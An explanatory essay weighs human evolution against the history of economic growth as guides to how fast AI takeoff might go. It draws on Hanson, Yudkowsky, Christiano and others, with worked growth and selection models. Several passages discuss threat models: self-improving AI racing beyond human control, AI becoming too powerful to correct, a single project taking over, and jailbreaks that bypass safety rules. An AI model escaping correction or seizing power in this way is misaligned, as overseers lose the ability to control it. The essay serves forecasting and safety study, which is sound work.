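# Human evolution or ordinary technology as the reference class for AI takeoff

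## What AI takeoff is and what a reference class does

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being roughly as useful as a human worker to being far beyond human ability. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes it as a period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so forecasters rely on comparisons with things that have already happened. Some compare it with human evolution, and others with economic growth and the way engineers improve their machines.

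The dispute goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. Hanson expected takeoff to resemble the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades or longer. Yudkowsky expected it to take a few hours to a few years. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts this history in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). According to him, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later became the main defender of the gradual view, with his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) then went through that essay almost line by line in a written exchange.

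### Speed and continuity

People who argue about takeoff often mean different things by "fast" and "slow". The simplest meaning is calendar time. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a system reaches roughly human level to the point when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity together. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

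Continuity is a different property that concerns what people could have expected. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett (2020) calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI arrives roughly on the path extrapolated from past progress, and discontinuous if it lands far above that path. Barnett adapted the idea from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain.

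The speed of a takeoff is separate from its continuity. Suppose that some score of AI ability rises steadily by about 21 per cent a month, so that it goes from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 in three years. This rise is very fast, but it is also continuous, because anyone who had plotted the first three values would have predicted the fourth. Now suppose instead that the score gains one point a year for twenty years, ten points in a single week, and then one point a year again. That week is a large discontinuity, because it brought ten years' worth of progress. But if AI far beyond human ability lies another forty points up, it will still take forty years to arrive. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, makes the same distinction in its textbook, where it explains that a fast takeoff can follow a predictable pattern and a slow one can come through surprising breakthroughs.

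One complication with defining continuity is that a rise can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. Alexander asks us to imagine an AI whose intelligence triples every year from a tiny starting value, while people can measure it only vaguely. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The AI improved at the same rate in both years, but people would see that only afterwards, once they had found the right measure to plot.

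The other complication is that "extrapolating from past progress" doesn't specify which period to extrapolate from. Barnett points out that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a careful forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster who used a longer series of economic upheavals might have done better.

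### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano wanted a definition that people could check against a number, so he used world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He also expects output to double in eight years before it doubles in two.

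The table shows two invented histories of world output, each starting from 100.

| Year | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 103 |
| 2 | 125 | 106 |
| 3 | 150 | 109 |
| 4 | 200 | 113 |
| 5 | 300 | 116 |
| 6 | 600 | 250 |

In the first history, output doubles between year 0 and year 4, and first doubles within a single year between year 5 and year 6. In the second, output grows by 3 per cent a year and then suddenly more than doubles. The four years that end with this jump do not count as an earlier doubling, because they are not over when the jump begins.

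A "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 per cent a year, which the world economy has never come near. Such a takeoff might be over within a few years, in which case Bostrom would call it moderate. The LessWrong forum post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* criticises the use of "slow" to mean "smooth". It suggests that a smooth takeoff would probably take less calendar time on average than an abrupt one, because each improvement in AI would feed into the next.

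The test also allows a third outcome, which Barnett calls "no takeoff", in which world output never doubles within a year. Alexander reports that Christiano, though he defends the gradual view, gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Yudkowsky objects to measuring takeoff by output.

### Reference classes, and the outside and inside view

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to predict it. Suppose a family wants to add a room to its house. The builder estimates fourteen weeks by adding up the stages: three weeks for the foundations, four for the walls, three for the roof, and four for wiring and plaster. This is the inside view, a prediction from how the particular case works. A neighbour might ignore the plans, ask how long the last twenty extensions in the town took, and predict six months if most of them took about that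 long. This is the outside view, a prediction from the record of similar cases.

The inside view tends to produce forecasts that are too optimistic. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had predicted, even though the experimenters asked them late in the year, when they should have known how their work was going. The article also describes the Sydney Opera House, which opened in 1973, ten years late, at a cost of 102 million Australian dollars against an initial budget of 7 million. The Opera House is weaker evidence of optimism because politicians had deliberately published a low figure to get the project approved, a motive the students did not have.

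In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) describes the outside view as a procedure in which the forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. He illustrates it with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared, which he had not thought to consider. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up, and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. The team pressed on and finished eight years later.

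The hard part is choosing the class. Flyvbjerg requires it to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members are comparable, and these requirements are in tension. In his data, actual costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 per cent for railways, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 per cent for roads. An underground railway is both a railway and a tunnel. If its planners expect it to cost 100 million, the railway class suggests a final cost of about 145 million and the bridge and tunnel class about 134 million, and the procedure doesn't determine which class is right.

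For an underground railway, the two answers are at least close. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a class is harder where precedents are scarce, as with new and unfamiliar technologies, and that a method built on precedent may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than any on record. AI takeoff raises both problems. Forecasters have no list of earlier takeoffs to consult, and the classes they propose instead give answers that differ by far more than a tenth.

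### Natural selection and gradient descent

One of those classes rests on a likeness between the process that produced human brains and the process that produces modern AI systems.

Natural selection acts on differences between members of a species, which arise partly because they carry different genes. Parents pass their genes on with occasional copying errors, called mutations. If a gene variant helps its carriers leave more surviving offspring, a larger share of the next generation will carry it. Suppose that one individual in a thousand has a variant that increases the number of its offspring by 1 per cent. In the simplest model, which ignores chance, the variant spreads to half the population in about 700 generations, or some 17,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Meanwhile, other variants arise and spread or die out in the same way. Selection favours variants that increase reproductive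 success, which biologists call fitness. Nobody sets this criterion, and selection doesn't depend on future benefits, so it doesn't favour a change that would help only in combination with several later changes.

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run the network on examples and compute a score, the loss, for how wrong its outputs are. They then calculate how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and nudge each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 1, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. The network outputs 2, and the loss, the square of the error, is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so the weight should go up. With a step size of 0.05,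 it rises by 0.8 to 1.8, which brings the output to 3.6 and the loss to 5.76. A second step brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, the correct value. Training a large model repeats this process with fresh examples, adjusting billions of weights at once.

Both processes therefore improve a system in small steps, guided by a score, and neither requires anyone to understand the resulting system. They run at very different speeds. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said that gradient descent can learn certain shallow patterns far faster than evolution accumulates genes.

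### The two comparisons and what hangs on them

The first comparison uses human evolution as the guide to AI takeoff. The human lineage split from that of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, a short time in evolutionary terms, and humans have since become more capable than any other animal. AI might likewise stay at a modest level for a long time and then quickly develop abilities of a completely different kind.

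The second comparison is to the history of economic growth and engineered technologies, which mostly advance in steps that are predictable from past trends. If AI follows this pattern, slightly weaker systems will already have changed the world a great deal before the most powerful ones arrive.

The choice affects how much warning people would get. Alexander writes that in a gradual takeoff, people would see that something enormous was under way before the danger became extreme, and would have time to test systems slightly below human level and involve governments. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which trick an AI system into ignoring its safety rules. If progress is slow enough, developers can fix these weaknesses as they are discovered. In a fast takeoff, developers might have to find them all before release, because a system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix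 was ready.

It also affects how useful AI would be beforehand. Christiano expects very powerful AI to transform the economy before incredibly powerful AI exists. He describes the opposite view as one in which growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent in between. Yudkowsky rejects that description of his view. He mainly expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone.

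Control over the outcome would also differ. On Alexander's account, the first developer to succeed in an abrupt takeoff might hold all the power, and would need to have its safety methods ready with no chance for trial and error. In a gradual takeoff, many companies and states would shape the result through ordinary political and economic competition, which would give more people a say but make the outcome harder to steer. He concludes that the slower the takeoff one expects, the less one should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more on being able to influence governments and companies as the new systems arrive.

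## The case for human evolution as the guide

People who use human evolution as a guide to AI takeoff point out that our lineage learned to write, split the atom and travel to the Moon in the short time since it split from chimpanzees. The online essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* summarizes this "hominid evolution argument" as the inference that, because humans gained capability very rapidly compared with earlier progress, AIs may at some point begin to do the same. In this debate, "hominid" means humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.

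Yudkowsky developed the argument in blog posts during his 2008 debate with Hanson, and returned to it in a technical report five years later.

### Breaks that no trend foretold

Yudkowsky's *The First World Takeover* (2008) starts with the origin of life, well before the hominids. It describes a universe in which very little happened for nine billion years. Stars formed and burned out, but longer-lived stars did not pass on whatever made them last. Then a molecule, or a cycle of molecules, began to make copies of itself, and some of the copies contained errors. A few of the errors produced better copiers, which spread and made errors of their own. This was the first process to search and to build on its earlier successes.

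Yudkowsky thinks the tiny amount of matter involved was unimportant. He imagines replacing the first few tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen cells from the future. The mass of living things would shrink, but life would be billions of years further along, because those cells carry the results of a long search. He concludes that nobody could have predicted the first replicator by extending earlier trends. Predicting it would have required a detailed causal model, and he doubts that he would have managed it himself.

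One reader objected that AI is a different case because nothing in the earlier universe hinted at replicators, whereas Hanson already expected a very large change, brought about by computer emulations of human brains. This is a good objection. The origin of life shows that trends can miss an enormous change, but it doesn't show that someone who already forecasts an enormous change is wrong about what kind it will be.

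Another of the 2008 posts, "Life's Story Continues", deals with the later steps in evolution and is reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). In the post, Yudkowsky argues that improvement can get easier as organisms become more complex, because an organism with more genes has more places where a good mutation can occur. He also argues that evolution rarely hit on inventions that speed up evolution itself because selection ignores future benefits. Such inventions could spread only if they also helped their carriers almost at once, so they may be easy for a designer who can look ahead, and easier still for an AI working on its own design. Hanson replied that an innovation's importance also depends on other things, such as how much new territory it opens up.

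### Believer and Skeptic

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue in which two observers who have never seen an intelligence argue about what the first talking apes might do. Believer expects that brains, building on one another's ideas through language, will design complex machines much faster than natural selection can. He means about a thousand times faster, but Skeptic takes him to mean about 50 per cent faster, in which case brains might catch up in another eight billion years.

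Skeptic's objections are all reasonable on the evidence he has. Animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years and have built nothing of the kind. The best thing the hominids have made is a handaxe, which is crude next to a dividing cell. Improvement runs into diminishing returns. The apes also have no way to build anything complicated, since they can't control ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Believer can only answer that they will think of a way, and Skeptic accuses him of treating brains as magic. Believer's boldest prediction is that in a billion years brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years, a mark human engineers passed long ago.

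Skeptic also asks why hominids would get far ahead of chimpanzees. The two species share about 95 per cent of their genomes, so he expects chimpanzees to be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. Believer replies that the effort of explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will outweigh anything it can offer in return, and that a little more brain complexity might bring much more ability. He suggests that learning might compound over a long childhood, that slightly better abstraction might make the search for ideas much faster, or that the chimpanzee brain might lack a single necessary part, but he doesn't know which explanation is right.

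The dialogue is a good warning against rejecting a forecast because it sounds absurd, but it gives no reason to think any particular forecast is probable. Yudkowsky accepted this in the comments, where he called the comparison a surface analogy and said that if it had proved anything, the debate would have been over.

### The last gear and the flight of stairs

Yudkowsky made Believer's missing part a more definite idea in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He suggests that general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems of very different kinds, may work like a machine that is almost useless until someone adds the last gear. If so, an AI could lack general intelligence until one modest design change gave it that ability in every domain.

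An example from *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) helps explain why a small change could have such wide effects. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, because this solves a problem they often meet, and later a separate ability to add six to odd numbers. Such rules accumulate until they cover nearly everything in the creatures' surroundings, so a creature that grasped general addition would do only slightly better there. But it could also add numbers that none of its ancestors had met, and so keep accounts or plan a bridge.

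Yudkowsky calls the evidence for a last gear only a light suggestion, because enough time has passed since the split from chimpanzees for many separate changes to accumulate. He proposes instead a cascade, in which each improvement made the next more likely and "we fell up the stairs". Modelling other apes may have led to better self-modelling, which made language possible. Language then led to politics, which favoured apes who could outwit their rivals. He admits that this order of events is a guess, based on a single case, and that evolution works very differently from human thought.

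A last gear and a cascade would look equally abrupt from a distance, but they have different implications for AI. A last gear could take developers by surprise, because the machine's earlier performance might give no sign of it. A cascade would produce a series of increasingly capable intermediate systems that people could observe, though the systems might follow one another quickly.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. In Chicago in 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built a pile of uranium and graphite layer by layer. As long as each fission caused fewer than one further fission on average, the radiation rose a little with each adjustment and then levelled off. When the average reached 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a rise of more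 than 16,000-fold. He could run it safely because he had calculated in advance which layer would take the average past 1, but nobody can yet do the same calculation for minds.

Yudkowsky expects something similar when an AI can improve its own design. Natural selection improved hominid brains at a roughly steady or rising rate, but the brains did not redesign themselves. If a constant outside force adds m units of ability a year, ability grows by m × t over t years. If the ability itself does the improving, so that it grows at a yearly rate of m times its current level, it is multiplied by e to the power m × t over the same period. With a starting level of 1 and m at 0.1, ability reaches 6 after fifty years of steady improvement and about 148 after fifty years of self-improvement. Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving AI will either run out of improvements quickly or race ahead, which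 he calls going "foom", and that it is unlikely to improve at a comfortable human pace.

A reader pointed out that m could have any value, so the equation doesn't determine whether growth is fast or slow. With m at 0.01, the two levels after fifty years are 1.5 and 1.65, which hardly differ. The equation supports Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement changes the shape of the curve, but he needs evidence about the size of the returns to claim that the curve will be steep.

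### Returns to brain size

The most careful attempt to find such evidence in hominids is Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), in which he treats brain growth as an investment and examines what it yielded. He starts from the estimates that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and that the growth took about five million years. The usual measurements, about 1,350 cubic centimetres for humans and a little under 400 for chimpanzees, give a ratio closer to three and a half, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

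He thinks most of the gap in ability comes from the brain's algorithms rather than its size. Organs can change size quickly when selection strongly favours it, so if enlarging the brain of Australopithecus, an early hominid, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have produced one much sooner.

The fourfold increase in brain size also counts against one reason for doubting that AI can improve quickly. Some people have argued that each equal step in intelligence requires many times more computing hardware than the last, so an AI would soon run out of machines. If brains had worked that way, the step from Australopithecus to humans might have taken a hundredfold increase, even with five million years of improvement in the brain's algorithms.

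Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system, for example. Selection tends to balance energy use across organs, because an animal that moves energy from a less useful organ to a more useful one leaves more offspring. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, or if extra brain tissue added little thinking, selection would favour a smaller brain that left more energy for other organs. Hominid brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional tissue more valuable, and that the benefits of additional thinking continued to outweigh the energy it used. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may spend more on lighting, because each unit of electricity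 produces more light.

As Yudkowsky himself says, this argument establishes a direction but not a quantity. It doesn't show how much ability would increase if the brain doubled in size and its algorithms stayed the same. Brains may have stopped growing because large-headed babies are hard to give birth to, in which case their final size is little evidence about the returns to larger brains. On the other hand, Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so selection has probably not strongly favored larger brains in recent times. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that correlation.

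He finds more support in the dates. By his figures, the step from Australopithecus to Homo erectus, a later and larger-brained hominid, took 3.2 million years, and the step from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens 1.8 million. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, the later step should have taken longer, perhaps ten times as long. He concedes that these species are convenient markers and may not represent equal gains. He then falls back on the general record of brain sizes, tools and campfires, in which progress seems to him steady or slightly accelerating.

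Selection for cleverness may have grown stronger over the same period, as hominids came to compete more by their wits. Stronger selection could have kept progress steady even as improvements became harder to find. Yudkowsky accepts that the pressure probably rose, but thinks it could only have made up for so much. In a population of size N, a mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years. With a 0.03 per cent advantage, it has a 0.06 per cent chance and needs more than two million years. If improvements to the brain had become that small, hardly any of them would have spread.

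However, the formula gives a minimum only for reproductive advantage, and a small gain in ability might have brought a large reproductive advantage if hominids preferred the cleverest mates. Yudkowsky says this should somewhat lower our estimate of the returns. Christiano raises a more damaging objection, that evolution was barely selecting for the abilities that make humans powerful. This calls into question whether the record measures the difficulty of building intelligence at all.

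### From natural selection to engineers

Human evolution bears on AI only if natural selection and engineering are linked in some way. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find each stage on the way to human intelligence at least as easy as natural selection did. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved only a handful of times because half a wheel is no use to an animal. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and work backwards.

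Engineers might find every stage of building intelligence easier than evolution did, yet find different stages hardest. For example, they might take eighty years to build an AI with the abilities of Homo erectus and ninety more to reach those of Homo sapiens, even though evolution made the second step comparatively fast. Yudkowsky says this would astonish him. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, so anyone who could build a Homo erectus brain would already have built nearly all of a human one. He compares the remaining difference to the icing on a cake.

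But AI developers may not be building the kind of system that evolution built. Chess programs beat the best humans long ago by methods unlike human thought, and those methods did not carry over to other tasks. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that if developers matched Homo erectus by such methods, they could still have far to go. The evolutionary comparison is therefore strongest for AI systems that resemble brains in the respects that matter, but it doesn't establish which respects those are.

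### The argument in premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before the human and chimpanzee lineages split a few million years ago. (Fact about hominids)
2. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy. (Fact about hominids)
3. Humans can do an enormous range of things that chimpanzees cannot. (Fact about hominids)
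4. A modest change to an already capable brain therefore brought a very large gain in ability, and improvements did not become much harder to find along the way. (Inference about hominids)
5. AI developers can find improvements at least as easily as natural selection did, and will find the stretch around human level short, as it was in evolution. (Bridge to AI)
6. An AI that can do AI research will use its gains to make further gains, which hominids could not do with their brains. (Bridge to AI)
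7. AI will therefore probably go from modest ability to far beyond human ability in a short time. (Conclusion)

Few people dispute the three facts, but they could be explained another way. People may have become powerful mainly by accumulating knowledge across generations, with individual brains playing a smaller part. Someone could also accept the whole argument about hominids and deny that it applies to AI.

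We cannot infer from the facts about hominids how long "a short time" would be. A few million years is brief only in comparison with the history of animals. The seven million years since the split are about 1.4 per cent of the 500 million years that brains have existed, and the same share of the seventy years of AI research so far is about one year. There is little reason to expect the ratio to hold so exactly. Forecasts of days or weeks depend on the premise about self-improvement, for which human evolution offers no precedent.

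Hanson explained the gap between humans and other animals differently. He argued that humans gained such a vast lead because innovations could hardly spread between species (Hanson and Yudkowsky). A chimpanzee could not acquire a useful hominid mutation, but farmers could copy their neighbours, and the first farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads over those who came later. Yudkowsky agrees that hominids would not have pulled far ahead if their mutations had spread to other primates. Hanson's argument weakens the comparison with human evolution as evidence that one AI project would leave all others behind, because rival projects can copy each other or hire each other's staff. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the best AI systems, whoever owns them, would improve abruptly.

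### Whether any observer would see the same history

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth cannot show that it evolves easily. Even if it arose on only one planet in a trillion, everybody who wondered how easily it evolves would live on a planet where it had arisen. The step from ape to human may therefore have been extremely improbable, even though it happened here.

Yudkowsky answers with a result from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who analysed the problem in 2012, building on earlier work by Hanson. Suppose many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, one after another, and every lock takes longer than five hours on average, some ten hours and some a hundred. Almost everyone fails. The few who open all five spend about as long on a hundred-hour lock as on a ten-hour one, because anyone who took long on either ran out of time. Their lock openings are spread roughly evenly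 over the five hours.

Evolution's hard steps, the ones that would normally take longer than a planet has available, should likewise be spread out across the history of any planet that produces observers. A hard step is therefore unlikely to have taken only the few million years that separate humans from a chimpanzee-like ancestor. If, for illustration, there were five hard steps in a window of 4.5 billion years, the chance that a particular one took seven million years or less would be under 1 per cent, and the chance that it took fifty million or less would be about 5 per cent. The origins of life and of multicellular organisms are much better candidates for hard steps. Yudkowsky concludes that the path from that ancestor to humans was about as easy for natural selection as it looks.

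Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence, and on some views no correction is needed. The answer also covers only evolution since the first mammals. There may have been a very hard step before then, and AI developers might get stuck at the same point. Yudkowsky doubts that they would stay stuck, since engineers can often do easily what evolution almost never does. If he is right, AI could stall at a low level for a long time and then move quickly to human level and beyond.

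### The comparison in recent use

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used hominids to make a different point in a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. AI companies had improved their models for years by training them on more and more text. Sutskever argued that this method would end because there is only one internet. He then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass for mammals, with both scales logarithmic. Most mammals lie close to one line, but hominids lie on a steeper one, which means that their brain mass rises by a larger factor for each tenfold increase in body mass. Sutskever took this as a precedent for a different way to scale, and argued that AI researchers could find one too.

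Sutskever's claim is more modest than the hominid evolution argument. He argues from hominids that one method of scaling can reach its limits and another can take over. The graph shows how large brains grew relative to bodies, but does not measure how suddenly ability rose. It also mainly concerns size, whereas Yudkowsky attributed most of the human advantage to better algorithms.

Yudkowsky still uses the comparison in its stronger form. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a parable about gods who compete through the species they sponsor. About two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that he has nearly won. The other gods are baffled, because his creatures have no armour, claws or poison. Like Skeptic in the 2008 dialogue, they judge the hominids by the contests that other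 animals had won until then.

Another version of the argument, known as the "sharp left turn", concerns the training process. Pope describes it, then rejects it, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Its supporters regard evolution as an outer algorithm that produced an inner one, the human brain, which then gained new abilities far faster than evolution had been adding them. They expect gradient descent to similarly produce something inside an AI system that gains abilities much faster than further training could add them.

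## The case for the history of economic growth

Hanson compares AI takeoff with the few times the whole economy shifted to a much faster, sustained rate of growth. He thinks the next such shift could produce an economy that doubles every few weeks. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about who would share in the growth. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that smarter machines may greatly speed up the economy, but he finds it implausible that a single machine, built by one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could go within weeks from losing to an ordinary person to taking over the world.

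### Two million years of world output

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes human history as a series of growth modes, long eras in which the economy doubles in a roughly fixed time.

There are no economic records from prehistory, so Hanson started from a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated past output from population estimates. This is reasonable for most of history, when extra output mostly fed extra people and income per person hardly changed. De Long's figures for the time before 10,000 BC came from forty-year-old speculation by one author. Hanson replaced them with estimates of ten thousand people in about 2 million BC, which rests on genetic evidence, and half a million in about 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 data points.

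The slowest doubling time can be calculated from population figures. In "Economics Of The Singularity", a 2008 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Hanson says the population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million during the 2 million years in which our ancestors lived by hunting and gathering. That 400-fold rise is between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling took about 230,000 years.

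When one mode of growth replaces another, total growth can accelerate even if each mode grows at a constant rate. An economy might have an old part that doubles every 900 years and a new part that doubles every 15, with the new part starting at a thousandth of the size of the old. After 75 years the new part is still only 3 per cent as large as the old, and total growth has risen from about 0.08 to 0.2 per cent a year. After about 150 years the two parts are equal in size, and the economy grows at more than 2 per cent a year, about thirty times the initial rate.

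Adding the parts assumes they don't affect each other. Hanson preferred a more flexible formula, in which output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are the sizes of the two parts. When a is 1, this is a plain sum. An a above 1 makes the switch sharper, because the new part displaces the old one. An a between 0 and 1 makes it more gradual, because each part makes the other more valuable. He estimated a at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

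The table gives the results of this model in the May 2000 revision.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of output | Growth it added | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | about 480-fold | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 190-fold | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 580-fold so far | about 140 |

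Hanson dated industry to 2020 because he thought the change from farming was still under way. By his figures, the economy in 2000 was doubling about every 15 years and still speeding up.

Each speed-up is one doubling time divided by the next. For example, 909 years divided by 6.3 years is about 144. No economy came before foraging, so Hanson compared it with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years after animals became common.

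He then supposed that the next mode would speed growth up by one of the same three factors. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by 246, 152 and 144 gives about 9, 15 and 16 days. A world economy that doubles every 16 days would grow more than four-million-fold in a year.

### How much the forecast depends on the curve

Those three answers are close together only because Hanson had already chosen one way of fitting the data. A plain sum of four modes fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. It needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which makes some of the speed-ups much smaller. Under this model, the next doubling time could be about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years, but the final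 version of the paper, Hanson (2000), has a doubling time measured in days, though he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" it.

The date is even less certain. If every growth mode multiplies output by a similar factor before the next arrives, foraging and farming imply that the next mode should have arrived by 1996 at the latest. The growth of animal brains implies 2072, and another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson concluded that a dramatic change was likely within a century if faster modes are possible. A reader of Overcoming Bias complained that this is not much of a prediction, since most people who heard it would die before anyone could check it.

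Hanson ran one check, fitting both models to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with what followed. World output rose 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The plain sum forecast a 35-fold rise, while his preferred model forecast only a 22-fold rise because it put the arrival of industry about forty years too late. This supports the general approach, but it favours the plain sum, which gives a wider and slower range of forecasts.

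World output has grown much more slowly since 2000 than the preferred model predicted. In the model, the old and new parts of the economy become equal in 2020, when the formula gives a growth rate halfway between theirs, about 5.5 per cent a year, or a doubling in under 13 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reports that world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double. The 6.3-year doubling time from which Hanson calculated the next mode has never been observed.

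### Why machines might start a new mode

Hanson argues in the magazine article that most inventions leave the growth rate unchanged because each one improves only a small part of the economy. Even very advanced nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and that equipment accounted for less than a tenth of American output. Human labour is a much larger part of the economy, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

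He therefore expects the next mode to come from machines that can do most mental work as well as people. Firms could build these machines much faster than parents and schools can raise new workers. Each machine would cost less as computing became cheaper, and a bigger economy would spend more on improving computers. The machines would not need to be cleverer than people or to redesign themselves. Hanson thought the most likely route was whole brain emulation, in which researchers scan a human brain in detail and run a copy of it on a computer.

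Hanson is less confident about this than the printed article suggests. On Overcoming Bias, he said the article began "a bit too boldly". The magazine had him expecting a change more dramatic than the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, whereas in his last draft he wrote only that an equally dramatic one may come.

### What the earlier transitions suggest about AI

Hanson used these growth modes to argue about AI in *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias. It lists perhaps four past transitions: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, he compares Yudkowsky's scenario with the last three because it too would be a sudden and lasting rise in the growth of the world's overall capacity. He claims only that such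 events supply a "useful if weak" starting estimate, not that any law makes them alike.

Hanson infers from this history that lasting jumps in the growth rate are very rare. Dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the rate has jumped and stayed up only three times. An AI's ability to change its own design would be a new influence, and most new influences have not caused a jump. Hanson would make an exception if established growth theory, whose concepts he trusts more than newly invented ones, gave a reason to expect a jump from this one.

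Jumps in the growth rate look rarer when measured in years than in doublings of output. There have been three in two million years, so by that measure a jump in any given century is extremely unlikely. But there has been one about every eight or nine doublings, and the industrial economy has already doubled nine or ten times. Hanson is counting doublings when he says that we may be overdue for another transition. The rarity of jumps is thus a reason not to expect one from any particular invention, but it doesn't show that AI as a whole will leave growth unchanged.

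He also observes that the pioneers of each new mode gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than the pioneers of the previous one. He suggests three causes. First, pioneers may keep their lead for a fixed share of a doubling time, which now spans fewer generations. Output took roughly 9,000 generations to double among foragers and about 36 among farmers, but now doubles in less than one. Second, people have become better at sharing innovations, which early humans and chimpanzees could hardly do with each other. Third, trading partners can't displace each other as easily as strangers can. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little advantage over the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a large one over the rest of the world.

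Hanson admits that the first cause depends on how long a generation lasts, which could be very short for software. One reader questioned the second cause, writing that farmers and manufacturers could hardly hide their methods from their neighbours, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers, where rivals can't take it apart. If that is right, the trend towards wider sharing might reverse with AI, and three cases are too few to rule this out.

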